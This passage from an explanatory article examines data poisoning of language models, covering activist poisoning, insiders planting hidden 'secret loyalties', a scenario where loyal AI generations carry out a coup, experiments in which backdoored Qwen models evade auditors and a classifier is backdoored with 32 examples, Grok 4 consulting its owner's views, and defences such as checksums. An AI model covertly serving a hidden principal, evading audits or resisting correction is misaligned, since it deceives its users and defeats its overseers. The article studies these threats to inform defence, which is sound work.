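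TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes the activists' goal as making models less useful, and warns of collateral damage. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three Monash academics, is more sympathetic. It compares poisoning to workers' sabotage in labour disputes, and argues that poisoning could be justified civil disobedience if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval.

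The academics acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, which is a significant problem for this argument. A person who acts on a corrupted answer suffers the harm, while the company may never hear about it. The objection is weaker against artists who use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, because they alter their own images to make them useless for training and don't publish false claims.

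### Hidden loyalties

Staff at an AI company can add text to the training data directly, without relying on a crawler to find it. Some researchers worry that an insider, or a government with agents inside the company, could give a model a hidden loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines this as a deliberately planted tendency to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of the people who use or check the model.

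By this definition, a model that secretly advertised Gibble, the invented company in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, would have a very narrow loyalty, because it would act mainly on one kind of request and always do much the same thing. A model that looks for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods is a greater worry.

Forethought, a research organisation, made this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which considers the leaders of AI projects a greater danger than officials or foreign adversaries. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, until loyal systems control military equipment and carry out a coup. If models could pass on loyalty this way, the life of one model would no longer limit *T* in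 the test.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, urges researchers to prioritise the problem. It cites evidence that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. In one such experiment, described in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family to favour a principal under specific conditions. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what form the loyalty took.

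Checking the training data may fail as well. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. An insider could also attack the safeguards. In another experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that checks for harmful content.

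The best-known case of a commercial model favouring its owner was apparently an accident. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Because a model can favour its owner without anyone planting that loyalty, a deliberate one would be harder to prove. There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately put a broad hidden loyalty into a commercial model, and researchers have not established whether current methods can produce one.

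Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, explains that a planted loyalty could spread beyond its intended topics and give the attack away. Suppose Kim Jong Un wanted a model to favour North Korea's government only in conversations about Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere. Banerjee doubts this will be a serious obstacle, because the small loyalties researchers have planted so far stayed within their intended limits.

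Later training is a bigger problem for the attacker. If an insider plants the loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the loyalty has to survive three more months of training. The insider could try to train the model to resist correction, or wait until the end of the run. But companies continue to train their models after releasing them, so there may be no point at which the loyalty is safe from further training. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research, because attackers will probably need their help and because those systems could pass the loyalty on.

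### Simpler means for people with access

An insider with enough access to poison the training data may not need to. They could replace the model the company is running with a copy they fine-tuned, or add secret instructions to the original's prompt. Forethought makes this point in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). It suspects that leading companies cannot yet reliably prevent such a swap, and until they can, a swap is probably the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model.

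But companies can fairly easily stop an insider from swapping in a different model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short codes computed from a model's parameters that reveal any change. Once a company uses these and controls its prompts, an insider has to build the loyalty into the official model, and poisoning the training data is one way to do that. Forethought proposes blocking this route too, with a tamper-proof record of everything a model is trained on. Poisoning would therefore matter most at companies that have secured their finished models but not their training data.

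A chief executive may have a simpler option than poisoning, such as openly ordering staff to train the model to favour the company. DeepSeek's models, for example, openly follow Chinese rules on political speech. But customers and regulators can object to an open policy, so an executive who expects objections has a reason to prefer a hidden one. Banerjee and Aarne write that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

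Banerjee argues that hidden loyalties are still easier to defend against than AI systems that develop harmful goals by themselves. A hidden loyalty has to serve someone, and testers may have only about 25 people to check first, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies. Including everybody with access to training systems would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. Testers could also give the same task to models from competing companies and compare the results, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will move far ahead of the others, and this comparison would then stop working.

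### Exposure and the law

The test must also include the risk of punishment. If an attacker has a chance *q* of being exposed and would then lose *L*, the expected gain falls by *q* × *L*. For the phone-case company, a 5% chance of losing $100,000 in fines and sales, again an invented figure, would reduce the expected gain by another $5,000.

The law on poisoning is unsettled. Stuff reports that existing obligations mostly fall on developers, and that the EU's AI Act requires them to take measures against poisoning. It is less clear how the law treats individual poisoners, who may face criminal penalties under American or British computer misuse laws and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service.

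Legislators wrote the computer-misuse laws largely with hackers in mind. Someone who posts a false story on an open forum doesn't break into the developer's system, because the developer's own crawler collects the story. A prosecutor would have to argue that planting the text amounted to unauthorised interference with that system. Such a case would be much easier to make against someone who had stolen a password to alter a web page.

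An employee has a similar defence. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether it covers employees who sabotage a model using their authorized access. The employee would still risk dismissal and a civil lawsuit.

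Advertisers who poison training data can break the law even if poisoning itself is legal, because their text makes claims about products. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising, so smearing a rival is riskier than inventing praise for an unknown brand.

Poisoning hides the source of an answer better than it hides the campaign behind it. A prompt-level attacker can take a page down once it has worked, but a poisoner has to leave the text online until crawlers collect it. Common Crawl then keeps a copy in its public archives. Investigators can search those archives, as DFRLab did for the Pravda network, even years later and after the poisoner has deleted every post.
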